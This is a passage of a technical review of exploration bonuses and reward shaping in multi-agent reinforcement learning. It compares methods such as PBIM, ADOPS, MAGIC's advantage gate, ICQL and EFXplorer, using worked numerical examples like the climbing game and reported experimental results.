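A novelty bonus does not fit the original formula, because it depends on where the agent has been before as well as on its current state. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a simple way to convert it. Their method, PBIM, pays the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode and then takes it all back. If the bonuses are F₀, F₁ and so on, and the episode has N steps, the last step earns

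−[F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ]

Dividing by powers of γ makes up for the discount on the final step. For example, with γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1 and 2 in a three-step episode, the last step's bonus is −(1/0.81 + 2/0.9) = −3.46. The discounted total is 1 + 1.8 − 0.81 × 3.46 = 0.

From any point in the episode, the agent's remaining return differs from the remaining task return only by the subtraction of bonuses it has already collected. Its next action cannot change those bonuses, so the best action stays the same. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on later actions. Count-based bonuses and RND meet this condition. MAGIC's influence bonus seems to meet it too, since it uses a model's predictions of later steps rather than the actual steps.

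A bonus that is later subtracted in full can still affect learning, because the subtraction comes late and the agent takes time to connect it with the actions that earned the bonus. Until then, the agent explores as if it would keep the bonus. Forbes and colleagues describe this delay as a benefit, but it also means that the bonus helps only while the critic is wrong. If the critic predicted the subtraction perfectly, each action would have the same advantage as it would without a bonus, and the agent would explore no more than before.

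The final penalty that cancels the bonuses can also mislead the agent. Novelty bonuses are usually positive, so most steps give a small bonus and the last step gives a large penalty. The agent may learn that the places it reaches late in an episode are bad, although the goal is often one of them. A normalised version of PBIM therefore subtracts the average bonus from each step's bonus, which makes the expected final penalty zero.

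Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM in DoorKey, a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The only task reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 640 steps. The bonus is α/n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in its current position during the episode, with or without the key. The table shows how many training steps each method needed and how long its episodes were afterwards, for a weak bonus (α = 0.005) and a strong one (α = 0.025).

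| Method | Weak: training steps | Weak: episode length | Strong: training steps | Strong: episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Never learned | 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Never learned | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

The agent without a bonus also differs between the two settings because the researchers raised γ from 0.99 to 0.995 for the strong bonus. The higher γ seems to have made the task harder. Normalised PBIM learned almost five times as fast as the ordinary bonus and found a shorter route when the bonus was strong, but it learned more slowly than the ordinary bonus when the bonus was weak. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in easier tasks the agent can learn about the repayment before solving the task and then ignore the bonus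 too soon.

Normalisation also mattered in a test where an agent had to walk along a cliff without falling off. Neither the agent with an RND bonus nor the one with unnormalised PBIM ever reached the goal. The agent with normalised PBIM did as well as one with no bonus. When the researchers made the cliff much longer, so that the agent needed to explore, the agent with normalised PBIM got more reward than the one with no bonus, but no method learned a stable policy.

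### Why repayment fails in long episodes

The penalty that cancels a bonus has to make up for discounting, so it grows exponentially with the delay. In MAGIC's predator-prey task, with 25 steps and γ = 0.95, a bonus from the first step would lead to a final penalty 3.4 times as large. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 13 in a 256-step episode and about 23,000 in a 1,000-step episode, where a small early bonus could produce a penalty large enough to overwhelm everything the agent has learned.

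A shorter delay limits this growth. Generalised reward matching (GRM), a general version of PBIM, lets the algorithm take back each bonus at any later step, or in parts over several steps. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM covers every form of potential-based shaping that preserves the best policies. With a fixed delay of D steps, the reward becomes F_t − F_{t−D}/γᴰ until the end of the episode, when the algorithm takes back all remaining bonuses. A delay of zero cancels each bonus immediately, and a delay as long as the episode gives PBIM. A short delay keeps the amount taken back small but gives the bonus less time to influence the agent.

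Neither PBIM nor GRM worked well in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes are long and an agent needs a bonus to find much reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents trained with PBIM never earned any task reward. GRM did best with a one-step delay, but over ten runs it still scored below an ordinary RND bonus, both with normalisation (p = 0.009) and without it (p = 0.031).

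The researchers also tested PIES, an earlier method that fades the bonus to zero during training. The agent trains on task reward alone after that, so the bonus can't change which policy is best. They set the bonus to reach zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell quickly as the halfway point approached and never recovered. The agent apparently still needed the bonus to keep reaching the rewards it had found.

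### Correcting only the bonuses that mislead

The best policy can stay the same even if some bonuses never cancel out, as long as they don't raise a bad action's value above a good one's. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* uses this freedom in its method, ADOPS, which is based on a similar idea to MAGIC's gate.

ADOPS keeps separate critics for the task reward and the bonus. From these it calculates A_ext, the task advantage of an action, and A_int, the advantage of the same action when only the bonus counts. It then changes the bonus as follows:

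- If A_ext is negative but A_ext + A_int is not, it lowers the bonus until the sum is just below zero.
- If A_ext is zero or positive but A_ext + A_int is negative, it raises the bonus until the sum is zero.
- Otherwise, it leaves the bonus alone.

| Task advantage | Bonus advantage | Sum | Sum after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.45 | +2.0 | +0.55 | Just below 0 |
| −1.45 | +1.0 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
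| +1.4 | +0.4 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| +1.4 | −2.0 | −0.6 | 0 |

The first row matches the example of the two predators who blocked each other, where a bonus of 2 made a harmful step attractive. MAGIC would shrink that bonus, but perhaps not enough, while ADOPS removes exactly as much as needed. Unlike MAGIC, ADOPS also protects helpful actions that earn an unusually small bonus.

The rule compares each action with the agent's current policy rather than the best one, so on any given update it may favour a fairly good action over a better one. Forbes and colleagues prove that the agent still ends up with a policy that is best for the task, assuming that training converges, the critics are accurate, and the algorithm doesn't settle on a policy when changing a single action would be clearly better.

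In *Montezuma's Revenge*, ADOPS beat PIES and GRM, with 20 runs each for ADOPS and PIES and ten for each version of GRM. The best version of ADOPS also beat the ordinary RND bonus (p = 0.038). It phases in its correction from zero because the critics are unreliable early in training. Otherwise, the algorithm would cut an action's bonus if a critic wrongly estimated its task advantage as slightly negative.

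All these tests used a single agent, and most of the evidence for ADOPS comes from one game. In a team, a critic would have to estimate the value of joint actions that the team has rarely tried, which is also a difficulty for MAGIC's separate gates.

### How much does MAGIC's bound guarantee?

Yu and colleagues take the approach of limiting the bonus. Suppose the best policy's expected task return is higher than that of every other policy by at least Δ. They prove that it remains the best policy for the sum of task reward and bonuses if

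Nβc_max / (1 − γ) < Δ

Here N is the number of agents and c_max is the cap on the influence score. Each agent can earn a bonus of at most βc_max per step, so N agents can earn at most Nβc_max. Over an endless episode, the discounted total is at most Nβc_max/(1 − γ). If this total is smaller than Δ, the bonus cannot make another policy score higher than the best one.

Predator-prey has five agents, a weight of 0.05, a cap of 5 and γ = 0.95. The left-hand side is therefore 5 × 0.05 × 5 / 0.05 = 25. MAGIC's final return on this task was 57.6, so the largest possible bonus is substantial by comparison.

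The two figures are not quite comparable, because 57.6 is a sum over 25 steps and 25 is a discounted sum over infinitely many. Over 25 steps, the team could collect at most 18.1 in bonuses with discounting and 31.25 without. On the undiscounted scale of the final return, the best policy would have to beat every other policy by more than 31.25 points, whereas the difference between MAGIC's team and the backbone's was only 23.5.

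The requirement also becomes harder to meet as the team grows. In the ten-agent version of predator-prey, the largest undiscounted bonus is 62.5, more than the 51.2 that MAGIC's team scored.

The proof of this guarantee uses only the fact that the gate never exceeds 1, so the same bound applies to the ungated bonus. In practice the gate roughly halves the bonus, but a worst-case bound has to allow for steps where the gate is close to 1.

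A deeper problem is that there is usually no positive Δ. Suppose the best policy returns 60 and always taking a certain bad action would lower this to 50. A policy that takes the bad action in 1% of episodes returns 59.9, and one that takes it in 0.01% of episodes returns 59.999. Since other policies' returns can be arbitrarily close to the best return, there is no minimum positive gap between them, and the condition fails for any positive bonus. This applies to MAPPO, whose policies are probabilistic. MADDPG's policies are deterministic, but its agents choose from a continuous range of movements, and a tiny change in one movement will normally change the return only slightly.

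If the agents had a limited number of actions and could not randomise, a positive Δ might exist, but it could be very small. A mistake that loses 1 point in a situation that arises once in 1,000 episodes lowers the expected return by only 0.001. Two policies that differ only in situations the team never reaches have exactly the same return, so there may be more than one best policy.

The guarantee also concerns the total of all the agents' bonuses, whereas each agent learns from the task reward plus its own bonus. So an agent that changes its policy alone can gain at most 6.25 in undiscounted bonus over an episode, however large the team is. The best joint policy therefore remains an equilibrium if every such change would reduce task return by more than 6.25. But small changes again barely reduce task return, and the agents could still settle on a different equilibrium.

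The calculation is more useful as a limit on the task return lost to the bonus. As with any bonus, the policy that maximizes task return plus bonus loses no more task return than the extra bonus it collects, which on predator-prey is at most 18.1 with discounting. This holds without any Δ. Lowering the limit to 1 would require cutting the bonus weight from 0.05 to about 0.003, which might leave too little bonus to help. Yu and colleagues present the result as a limit on how far the bonus can shift the objective, not as a guarantee that the team will learn the best policy.

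### Exploring with a policy that nobody deploys

The remaining approach never trains the final policy on the bonus, so the bonus doesn't change which policy is best. It suits algorithms such as QMIX, which can learn from experience that a different policy collected. Similarly, EIPO's task-only policy learns from the exploring policy's experience.

Böhmer, Rashid and Whiteson (2019), in *Exploration with Unreliable Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that novelty estimates are often poor in teams. Each agent sees only part of the state, the networks behind the estimates keep changing, and an unexpected outcome may be due to any of the agents. Their method, ICQL, therefore uses two sets of learners:

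1. A central agent sees the full state and controls the whole team. It learns from the task reward plus a novelty bonus.
2. The decentralised agents, which the designer will eventually deploy, see only their own observations. They learn from task reward alone.
3. At the start of each episode, the algorithm chooses at random which of the two will control the team.
4. Both learn from all the stored episodes. After training, the designer discards the central agent.

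Böhmer and colleagues tested ICQL on a hunting task in which four agents start in the middle of a long grid. Prey in the valley is worth 5 and prey on the mountain is worth 10, but attempts to move uphill fail half the time. Catching either animal ends the episode, so a team that always catches the valley prey never gets the larger reward.

When the decentralised agents received the bonus directly, they learned faster than without it but failed to reach the best policy. With ICQL, they learned faster still and then hunted the mountain prey reliably. The distraction still showed in the average return during training, when the central agent controlled half the episodes, but it disappeared in tests without the central agent. The experiment used eight runs per method but covered only one task.

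In ICES, which rewards each agent for its own contribution to the next state, an agent follows its exploration policy with probability α at each step and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated task value. This is like ε-greedy exploration, except that the exploration policy favours actions with a large effect on the state instead of choosing at random. The exploration policy can use the full state because it is not deployed with the team.

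Li and colleagues tested ICES on football and StarCraft tasks with sparse rewards, where it generally learned faster and won more often than six existing methods. On a StarCraft task, ICES won about 60% of games when its exploration policy saw the full state, compared with about 20% when that policy saw only the agent's own observations.

The results were even worse when the researchers merged the two policies into one that learned from both rewards. But that version also summed the agents' separate bonuses into one shared bonus, so the drop could come from harder credit assignment as well as from mixing the two objectives.

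Another limitation of ICES is that its exploration policy maximises the immediate bonus rather than the total over an episode, so it is not rewarded for crossing familiar states to reach unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that looking only one step ahead may not be enough in more complicated tasks.

### The cost of learning from someone else's experience

Training the final policy without the bonus leaves its objective unchanged, but the policy still learns from experience that the bonus helped to produce. If the explorer always controlled the team, the final policy might never be trained on the situations it reaches by acting alone, and a single different decision could take the agents into a situation missing from the data. Böhmer and colleagues therefore let the decentralised agents control half the episodes, and report that other proportions also gave stable results.

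Teams create a further mismatch because the value of an action depends on what teammates do. Suppose again that holding a door switch is worth 10 if the teammate goes through, and that another job is worth 4. The teammate goes through in 90% of episodes controlled by a central agent, but in only 30% of those controlled by the decentralised agents. If the data contain equal numbers of both, the teammate goes through 60% of the time and holding the switch appears to be worth 6. The agent therefore prefers the switch to the other job, although holding it is worth only 3 without the central agent.

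Mixing policies at each step keeps the data closer to the final team's behaviour, but it interrupts coordinated sequences of actions. With five agents and α = 0.1, the chance that no agent explores is 59% at any given step, but only about 1 in 200 over ten steps in a row. The team may therefore see little evidence of how well a long joint plan would work without interruptions.

Schäfer and colleagues studied this kind of decoupling with a single agent in 2022. In their method, DeRL, one policy explores using the task reward plus a bonus, and another learns from the resulting data using the task reward alone. They found that DeRL was less sensitive than ordinary training with a bonus to the bonus's size and how quickly it faded. Training could become unstable when the two policies drifted apart, but penalising differences between them reduced this instability.

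A standard correction weights each piece of experience by the final policy's probability of taking that action divided by the explorer's. This becomes difficult in a team because the weights multiply across agents and time steps, so a few rare episodes can dominate an update. If each of five agents is twice as likely to take the recorded action under its final policy as under its explorer, the weight is 2⁵ = 32 for one step and 32,768 for three such steps.

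Separate policies do not guarantee good results. COIN also has them, but it performed worse than its backbone on most of the tasks Oh and colleagues tested.

### Choosing among several explorers

Iqbal and Sha use task reward to choose among policies trained with bonuses. They train five sets of team policies at once, each with the task reward plus a different kind of novelty bonus. At the start of each episode, a selector picks one set to control the team. The selector learns only from the task return of these episodes, with an added incentive to keep trying different sets. Every set learns from all the data, so training five sets needs no more episodes than training one.

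The researchers tested this in a grid world and in a three-dimensional maze based on the game *Doom*. In some tasks the agents had to collect all the treasures between them, in some they all had to reach the same treasure, and in others each agent had its own treasure. The table gives the number of treasures found, averaged over six runs. "Independent" means that each agent's bonus doesn't depend on what its teammates have explored.

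| Environment and task | Agents | Independent bonus | Best single bonus | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, all treasures | 2 | 0.14 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Grid, same treasure | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| Grid, same treasure | 3 | 2.66 | 3.00 | 1.80 |
| Grid, own treasure | 2 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| Maze, all treasures | 2 | 0.94 | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Maze, same treasure | 2 | 1.52 | 1.93 | 1.23 |
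| Maze, own treasure | 2 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 1.64 |

The best kind of bonus depends heavily on the task. When agents need to spread out, independent bonuses do badly, and rewarding each agent for continuing to explore regions it already knows better than its teammates do works best. When agents need to meet in one place, having one lead and the others follow often helps. The selector usually matches the best single bonus without knowing the task in advance, and beats it on the tasks with individual treasures.

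The selector is weak on the task where all agents have to reach the same treasure. Iqbal and Sha suggest that this task may require committing to one way of exploring early on, when the selector is still dividing its episodes among all five.

The selector reduces the harm from a bad bonus but does not remove the bonus from the deployed policy. If all five bonuses distract the team, it can only choose the least harmful one. Adding a sixth set of policies trained on task reward alone would let it drop the bonus. Because all the sets share their data, those policies could still learn from the others' exploration.

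## When does a gate suppress exploration that the team needs?

A gate based on task advantage reduces the bonus on steps that went worse than expected. Designers usually want this, but sometimes a team must take such steps before it can improve. The team may never have earned a reward, so the critic has no rewards to learn from. A better plan may increase reward only if several agents switch to it together. The benefit of a step may also come later than the critic has learned to predict.

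### Before the first reward

Without any reward, the one-step advantage is γV(s′) − V(s), the difference between two critic outputs that should be zero but rarely are exactly zero. If they are off by about 0.001, the advantages and their running standard deviation are roughly that size too. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation then scales the errors up to the size that real surprises would have. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of MAGIC's gates lie between 0.27 and 0.73, with an average of 0.5. Yu and colleagues add only 10⁻⁵ to the standard deviation, so the gate settles near 0.5 only if the critic's errors become even smaller than that.

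Exploration therefore continues, but the agents receive about half the bonus, and its size varies for reasons unrelated to what they discover. This variation can also mislead them for a while, because a critic changes gradually. If the critic overvalues one corner of the map, the gate is above average whenever the team moves towards that corner.

Other rules behave differently in the same state:

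| Rule | Bonus before the first reward |
|---|---|
| No gate | All of it |
| MAGIC's gate | About half, varying from step to step |
| Hard threshold at the average advantage | All of it on about half of steps, none on the rest |
| Hard threshold one standard deviation higher | All of it on about 16% of steps, none on the rest |
| EFXplorer's minimum rule | Guides learning mainly while an agent is behind its exploration budget |

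The hard thresholds use no better information than MAGIC's gate does, and the higher one removes most of the bonus. With EFXplorer, an agent ahead of its budget learns from the task advantage, which at this point is only critic error.

The budget might also fail to grow, because Son and colleagues update it only after an episode whose task return exceeds a running reference. If the reference starts at zero and every episode returns zero, the budget is never updated. Starting the reference below zero would avoid this. Their experiments do not test this problem because their tasks reward progress frequently.

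The first reward makes MAGIC's gate less noisy. Suppose the team earns 10 on one step in 10,000. Once the running statistics reflect this, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a critic error of 0.001 barely moves the gate from 0.5. The gate for the rewarded step is close to 1, but the steps that led to it still get about 0.5, the same as aimless wandering, until the critic learns that they lead to a reward.

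The gate showed no sign of slowing learning on predator-prey. The team's average return over all of training was 48.1 with the gate and 38.6 without it. But the task may have rewarded the team for approaching the prey, so the result is weak evidence about tasks with truly sparse rewards.

### When agents have to switch together

A team can also get stuck after it has found some reward. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes relative overgeneralisation, in which agents settle on a poor joint policy by adapting to teammates who have not yet learned to cooperate. An action from the best joint policy looks bad because the teammates rarely do their part.

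The standard example is the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier studied in 1998. Two agents each choose a, b or c once, and both receive the reward in the table. The game differs from Wildlife Rescue in only one entry.

| | Second agent: a | Second agent: b | Second agent: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **First agent: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **First agent: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

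Suppose each agent has learned to play c 90% of the time and still tries a and b 5% of the time each. The average reward is 4.215, with a standard deviation of about 3.0. Each game lasts one step, so the advantage is the reward minus the critic's prediction. If the critic correctly predicts 4.215, MAGIC's formula gives these gates:

| Joint action | Share of plays | Reward | Normalised advantage | Gate |
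|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play c | 81% | 5 | +0.26 | 0.56 |
| One plays a, the other c | 9% | 0 | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| First plays b, second c | 4.5% | 6 | +0.59 | 0.64 |
| First plays c, second b | 4.5% | 0 | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| One plays a, the other b | 0.5% | −30 | −11.4 | Almost 0 |
| Both play b | 0.25% | 7 | +0.93 | 0.72 |
| Both play a | 0.25% | 11 | +2.26 | 0.91 |

The gate is highest when both agents play a, but this happens only once in 400 plays. Much more often, one agent tries a alone and the gate falls to 0.20. Averaged over the partner's actions, an agent keeps 22% of its bonus when it plays a and more than half when it plays c. If the two actions had the same bonus before gating, the gated bonus would favour staying with c.

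However, MAGIC's bonus is far too small to make the first agent prefer a, even without the gate. The agent earns an average of −0.95 from a and 4.5 from c, so it would need at least 5.45 more bonus from a than from c. With the gate, the bonus for a would have to be about 24 before gating, even if c earned no bonus. MAGIC's largest possible bonus is 0.25 per step. In a game with milder penalties, the gate could be what stops the agent from preferring a.

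The agents would need a bonus only until both play a often enough to make it the better choice. If the partner plays only a or c, this happens once the partner plays a more than 5/16 of the time, or about 31%. The gate makes this threshold harder to reach by shrinking the bonus for lone attempts at a, which would have to become more common first.

The gate can help with smaller improvements. The first agent keeps about 62% of its bonus when it plays b, compared with 53% for c. As the agents explore less, the risk of a −30 falls, and the team can move up from c to both playing b, which earns 7. But the team is more firmly stuck at b. If both agents play b 98% of the time and try a and c 1% of the time each, the gate for a lone attempt at a is below 0.001, and both agents try a together only once in 10,000 plays.

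Giving each agent its own gate, as in the variant that Yu and colleagues tested, would not solve this. When the first agent plays a against c, the reward is 0, but b would have earned 6 and c would have earned 5, so the agent's individual advantage is −5.5. Under EFXplorer's even stricter rule, an agent with a task advantage of about −4.2 ignores its bonus completely unless its surplus is even lower.

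The problem also grows quickly with team size. If five agents each try the right action 5% of the time, they all do so together only about once in 3.2 million steps.

### Learners that discount bad outcomes

A gate shrinks the exploration bonus when an attempt goes badly. Some older methods take the opposite approach and reduce how much the bad result affects what the agent learns. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes relative overgeneralisation as agents adapting too cautiously to unreliable partners, and several of these methods as forms of optimism.

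*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains one of them, hysteretic Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q of each action's value. When a result differs from the estimate by δ, the agent updates the estimate as follows:

Q ← Q + αδ if δ is positive

Q ← Q + α′δ if δ is negative

The second learning rate, α′, is smaller than α, so good surprises change an estimate more than bad ones. If the two rates are equal, the method is ordinary Q-learning. As α′ approaches 0 and α approaches 1, it becomes distributed Q-learning, in which an estimate can only rise.

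In the climbing game, this can change which action looks best. The table shows roughly where the first agent's estimates would settle if its partner kept playing c 90% of the time and a and b 5% each, and the learning rates were small:

| α′ compared with α | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −0.95 | 4.25 | 4.5 |
| One tenth | 2.8 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| One hundredth | 9.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

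If α′ were one hundredth of α, the second agent would also rank action a highest, so both agents would switch to the best plan. But how small α′ must be depends on how much the partner explores. For a to overtake c, α′ must be below about 1/21 of α if the partner tries a and b 5% of the time each, and below about 1/88 if it tries them 1% of the time each. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that other researchers have blamed some of hysteretic learning's failures on this dependence.

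Lenient learning avoids a permanent bias by starting out optimistic and gradually giving bad results their full weight. This is meant to give the partners time to learn to cooperate before the optimism fades.

Optimistic learners can overestimate actions whose rewards depend on luck. Suppose an action gives a reward of 11 with probability 5%, −30 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, whatever the partner does. A hysteretic learner with α′ at one hundredth of α would value it at 9.0, but its true average is −0.95. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how lenient learners are misled by such rewards if they stay optimistic, but return to relative overgeneralisation if they learn the average. The paper's method tries to filter out the punishing results of failed coordination without discarding every bad result.

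Zhao and colleagues apply optimism to MAPPO by setting negative advantages to zero before each policy update. They do this because a negative advantage may come from the teammates' current behaviour rather than the action itself, a concern that applies equally to a gate. Their method found the best joint action in matrix games like this one. Across 19 tasks, including divided robots and the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, it beat strong baselines on 13 and matched them on the rest. They left environments with random rewards for future work.

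Discarding negative advantages may work better at preventing agents from settling on a poor action than at moving them off it. When the agents already play c 90% of the time, the first agent's average advantage after clipping is 0.34 for a and 0.71 for c, so the update would still favour c. The average is higher for c because playing c together usually beats the critic's prediction by a little. Discarding negative advantages is more likely to help at the start of training, before successes at a become so rare.

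### When the benefit arrives late

A helpful step can also have a negative advantage because its benefit comes later. MAGIC's one-step gate cannot identify such a step as helpful until the critic's value estimates reflect that benefit. How quickly this happens depends on the critic's training targets. In the MPE experiments, Yu and colleagues train V_ext on one-step targets, so a newly found reward first raises the value of the state just before it and only later the values of earlier states. In the StarCraft experiments, V_ext learns from returns, which include later rewards directly.

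The mutual-information and distance versions of the MAGIC paper differ on how much delayed rewards increase the gated three-step bonus's lead over the backbone on the StarCraft corridor map. In the mutual-information version, the lead doubles as the delay grows from zero to six steps. The distance version reports a lower backbone win rate with no delay but otherwise the same win rates, so the lead is 28.6 points with no delay, 26.1 with two steps, 32.7 with four and 31.2 with six. On these figures, the method keeps its advantage when rewards arrive late but does not gain much from the delay.

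Delaying the reward raises the win rate in some settings, and it is unclear why. With an eight-step influence score, the win rate rises from 68.4% with no delay to 76.4% with a four-step delay. With a ten-step score, it rises from 62.5% to 69.1% with a six-step delay. The delay makes the task harder for the backbone and does not make the influence model's predictions more accurate.

A delay in the reward could also make the gate respond at the wrong time. Suppose the agents kill an enemy and receive the reward six steps later. If the critic's value estimate rises at the kill, the gate opens then. If the estimate does not reflect that a reward is still due, part of the advantage appears six steps later, and the gate enlarges the bonus for whatever the agents are doing by then. The delay tests cannot show whether this happened, because they had no ungated version.

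### How often does a bad step lead to something better?

Son and colleagues provide more direct evidence by counting steps that looked bad at first but good over a longer horizon, meaning that the one-step task advantage was negative but the longer advantage, calculated with generalised advantage estimation, was positive. They measured how often EFXplorer learned from the bonus on these steps and compared this with a version whose exploration budget stayed at its low starting value.

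| Task | Training steps | Bad steps that looked good later | Learned from bonus: EFXplorer | Learned from bonus: fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMAS transport | 3 million | 31.5% | 28.8% | 2.5% |
| VMAS transport | 6 million | 56.3% | 80.1% | 20.7% |
| VMAS transport | 9 million | 39.2% | 76.4% | 44.5% |
| VMAS-wheel | 3 million | 57.5% | 37.4% | 3.7% |
| VMAS-wheel | 6 million | 47.0% | 58.1% | 0.7% |
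| VMAS-wheel | 9 million | 46.4% | 53.1% | 0.6% |

The third column is for EFXplorer, and the last two columns count only the steps that looked good later. A gate based on one-step advantage would tend to shrink the bonus on all of these steps, but many of them may not be real sacrifices. If the one-step advantages were independent random noise of equal size, about 35% of the negative ones would still have a positive longer advantage with the settings used here. The shares are clearly above 35% on VMAS-wheel and vary around it on transport.

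The rest of the table shows that the adaptive budget keeps the bonus active on these steps. It does not show that EFXplorer selects them specifically, because a higher budget makes agents learn from the bonus more often in general. Transport at six million steps shows some sign of selection, since agents learned from the bonus on 80.1% of the apparent sacrifices but on no more than 70% of all steps.

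Blocking exploration on these steps mattered more on some tasks than on others. On VMAS-wheel, the fixed-budget team almost never learned from the bonus on these steps, yet its return was nearly as high as the full method's. On transport, it learned much more slowly than the full method. Son and colleagues explain that the stricter method from safe reinforcement learning failed on transport because it treats a temporary drop in task advantage as a serious violation, so agents stop learning when the task requires exploration.

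The researchers also examined one episode on MPE-corridor, where the reward for approaching the goal leads agents into a jam. At two moments, the bonus favoured moving towards a wall or away from the goal, but the agents moved towards the goal. At the entrance, an agent took a short detour to avoid a collision, and its task reward fell while its bonus rose sharply.

This detour is the kind of exploration a gate ought to allow, but one episode can't show that the bonus caused it. Each collision carries a penalty of 1.5, so an agent trained on task reward alone could also learn to step aside. Counting detours in teams trained with and without the bonus would be more informative.

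### What happens when an agent loses its whole bonus?

Oh and colleagues compared two ways to divide exploration among the eight agents on MPE-corridor. Their usual method never reduces an agent's bonus weight below 10% of the team's weight. The alternative, water-filling from communication theory, can reduce it to zero. Both methods give more weight to agents with steadier bonuses, so the comparison tests cutting off exploration but not a gate based on task advantage.

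Water-filling gives agent i the weight

β_i = √max(0, ν − 1/SNR_i)

SNR_i is the agent's signal-to-noise ratio, the squared mean of its bonus divided by the variance. The algorithm chooses the level ν so that the squared weights add up to Nβ², where N is the number of agents and β is the team's weight. An agent gets zero weight if its ratio is below 1/ν.

Over ten runs each, the average return was −55 with water-filling (standard deviation 560) and 190 with the 10% floor (standard deviation 224). The difference in average return could be chance (p is about 0.2), but the floor also made results much more consistent, which is harder to attribute to chance.

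Oh and colleagues say that noisy estimates permanently cut off some agents. The formula alone does not make the cut permanent, since an agent with zero weight still has a measurable bonus and could qualify again. In practice it might not, if it stays in crowded places where its bonus remains erratic.

Water-filling can also give one agent far too much weight. Suppose β is 0.5 and all the SNRs are still low, with one agent at 0.0125 and the other seven at 0.01. Their 1/SNR values are 80 and 100, and the squared weights must add up to 2. The level ν is then 82, so the first agent gets a weight of √2, or about 1.41, and the others get nothing. A small difference in reliability has given one agent almost three times the intended weight of 0.5. The experiment does not show whether the excess or the missing bonuses did more damage. Adding a 10% floor to water-filling, with the same total, would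 help to separate the two effects.

### Keeping enough exploration

A floor is the simplest protection for an advantage gate too. The designer could replace κ with

κ′ = f + (1 − f)κ

where f is the smallest share of the bonus that always gets through. With f = 0.1, the gate for a lone attempt at a in the climbing game rises from 0.20 to 0.28. When the team is stuck on b, it rises from below 0.001 to about 0.10. But the floor applies to harmful steps as well. When the prey slipped past the predators, the gate would rise from 0.12 to 0.21. The right floor therefore depends on whether the team suffers more from interference or from too little exploration.

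Too little exploration can leave a team stuck. *ARMS* (2026), which introduces a reward-shaping method for teams with sparse rewards, reports that a low exploration coefficient of 0.023 led to almost no throughput in one set of experiments. The paper explains that agents keep adapting to each other, so they can quickly settle into stable but poor repetitive behaviour, especially when they block one another.

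Before the first reward, a warm-up makes more sense than a permanent floor. The algorithm could give the full bonus at first and phase in the gate once the team has earned task reward in, say, 100 episodes. Counting rewarded episodes is safer than counting training steps, because the critic might still have no rewards to learn from after millions of steps. ADOPS phases in its correction for a similar reason, and the return-based schedule from Oh and colleagues is also meant to encourage exploration while returns are low. A warm-up would not help a team that has settled on a poor plan, because by then the gate is fully active.

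When the benefit of exploration comes late, the gate could use an advantage computed over more steps. The counts from VMAS suggest that this would change the gate on many steps, though some of those changes would only reflect noise. It would make no difference in the climbing game, where an agent trying action *a* alone brings no later benefit.

Methods with a performance floor also need a reference that the team can realistically beat. Son and colleagues tried using the best return so far and found that budgets grew too slowly. This happens because new records become rare. If performance is steady and returns vary randomly, the kth batch of episodes has a 1/k chance of containing a new record, so by the 50th batch the budgets have only a 2% chance of changing. Their usual running reference rises more slowly, so more episodes can beat it.

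None of these changes makes agents explore at the same time, which the climbing game requires. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that when several joint actions are equally good, the result can be arbitrarily bad if each agent independently chooses its part of a different one, so agents need a shared convention or a shared random seed. A shared random signal would also help agents test a new plan together. If it made both agents play a in 5% of games, they would earn 11 once in 20 plays instead of once in 400, and the gate would be wide open each time. MAVEN uses a shared random variable to coordinate exploration like this, but it did worse than its backbone on five of the seven tasks that Oh and colleagues tested. Combining shared exploration with an advantage gate might work better, since the gate could then favour the joint experiments that succeed.
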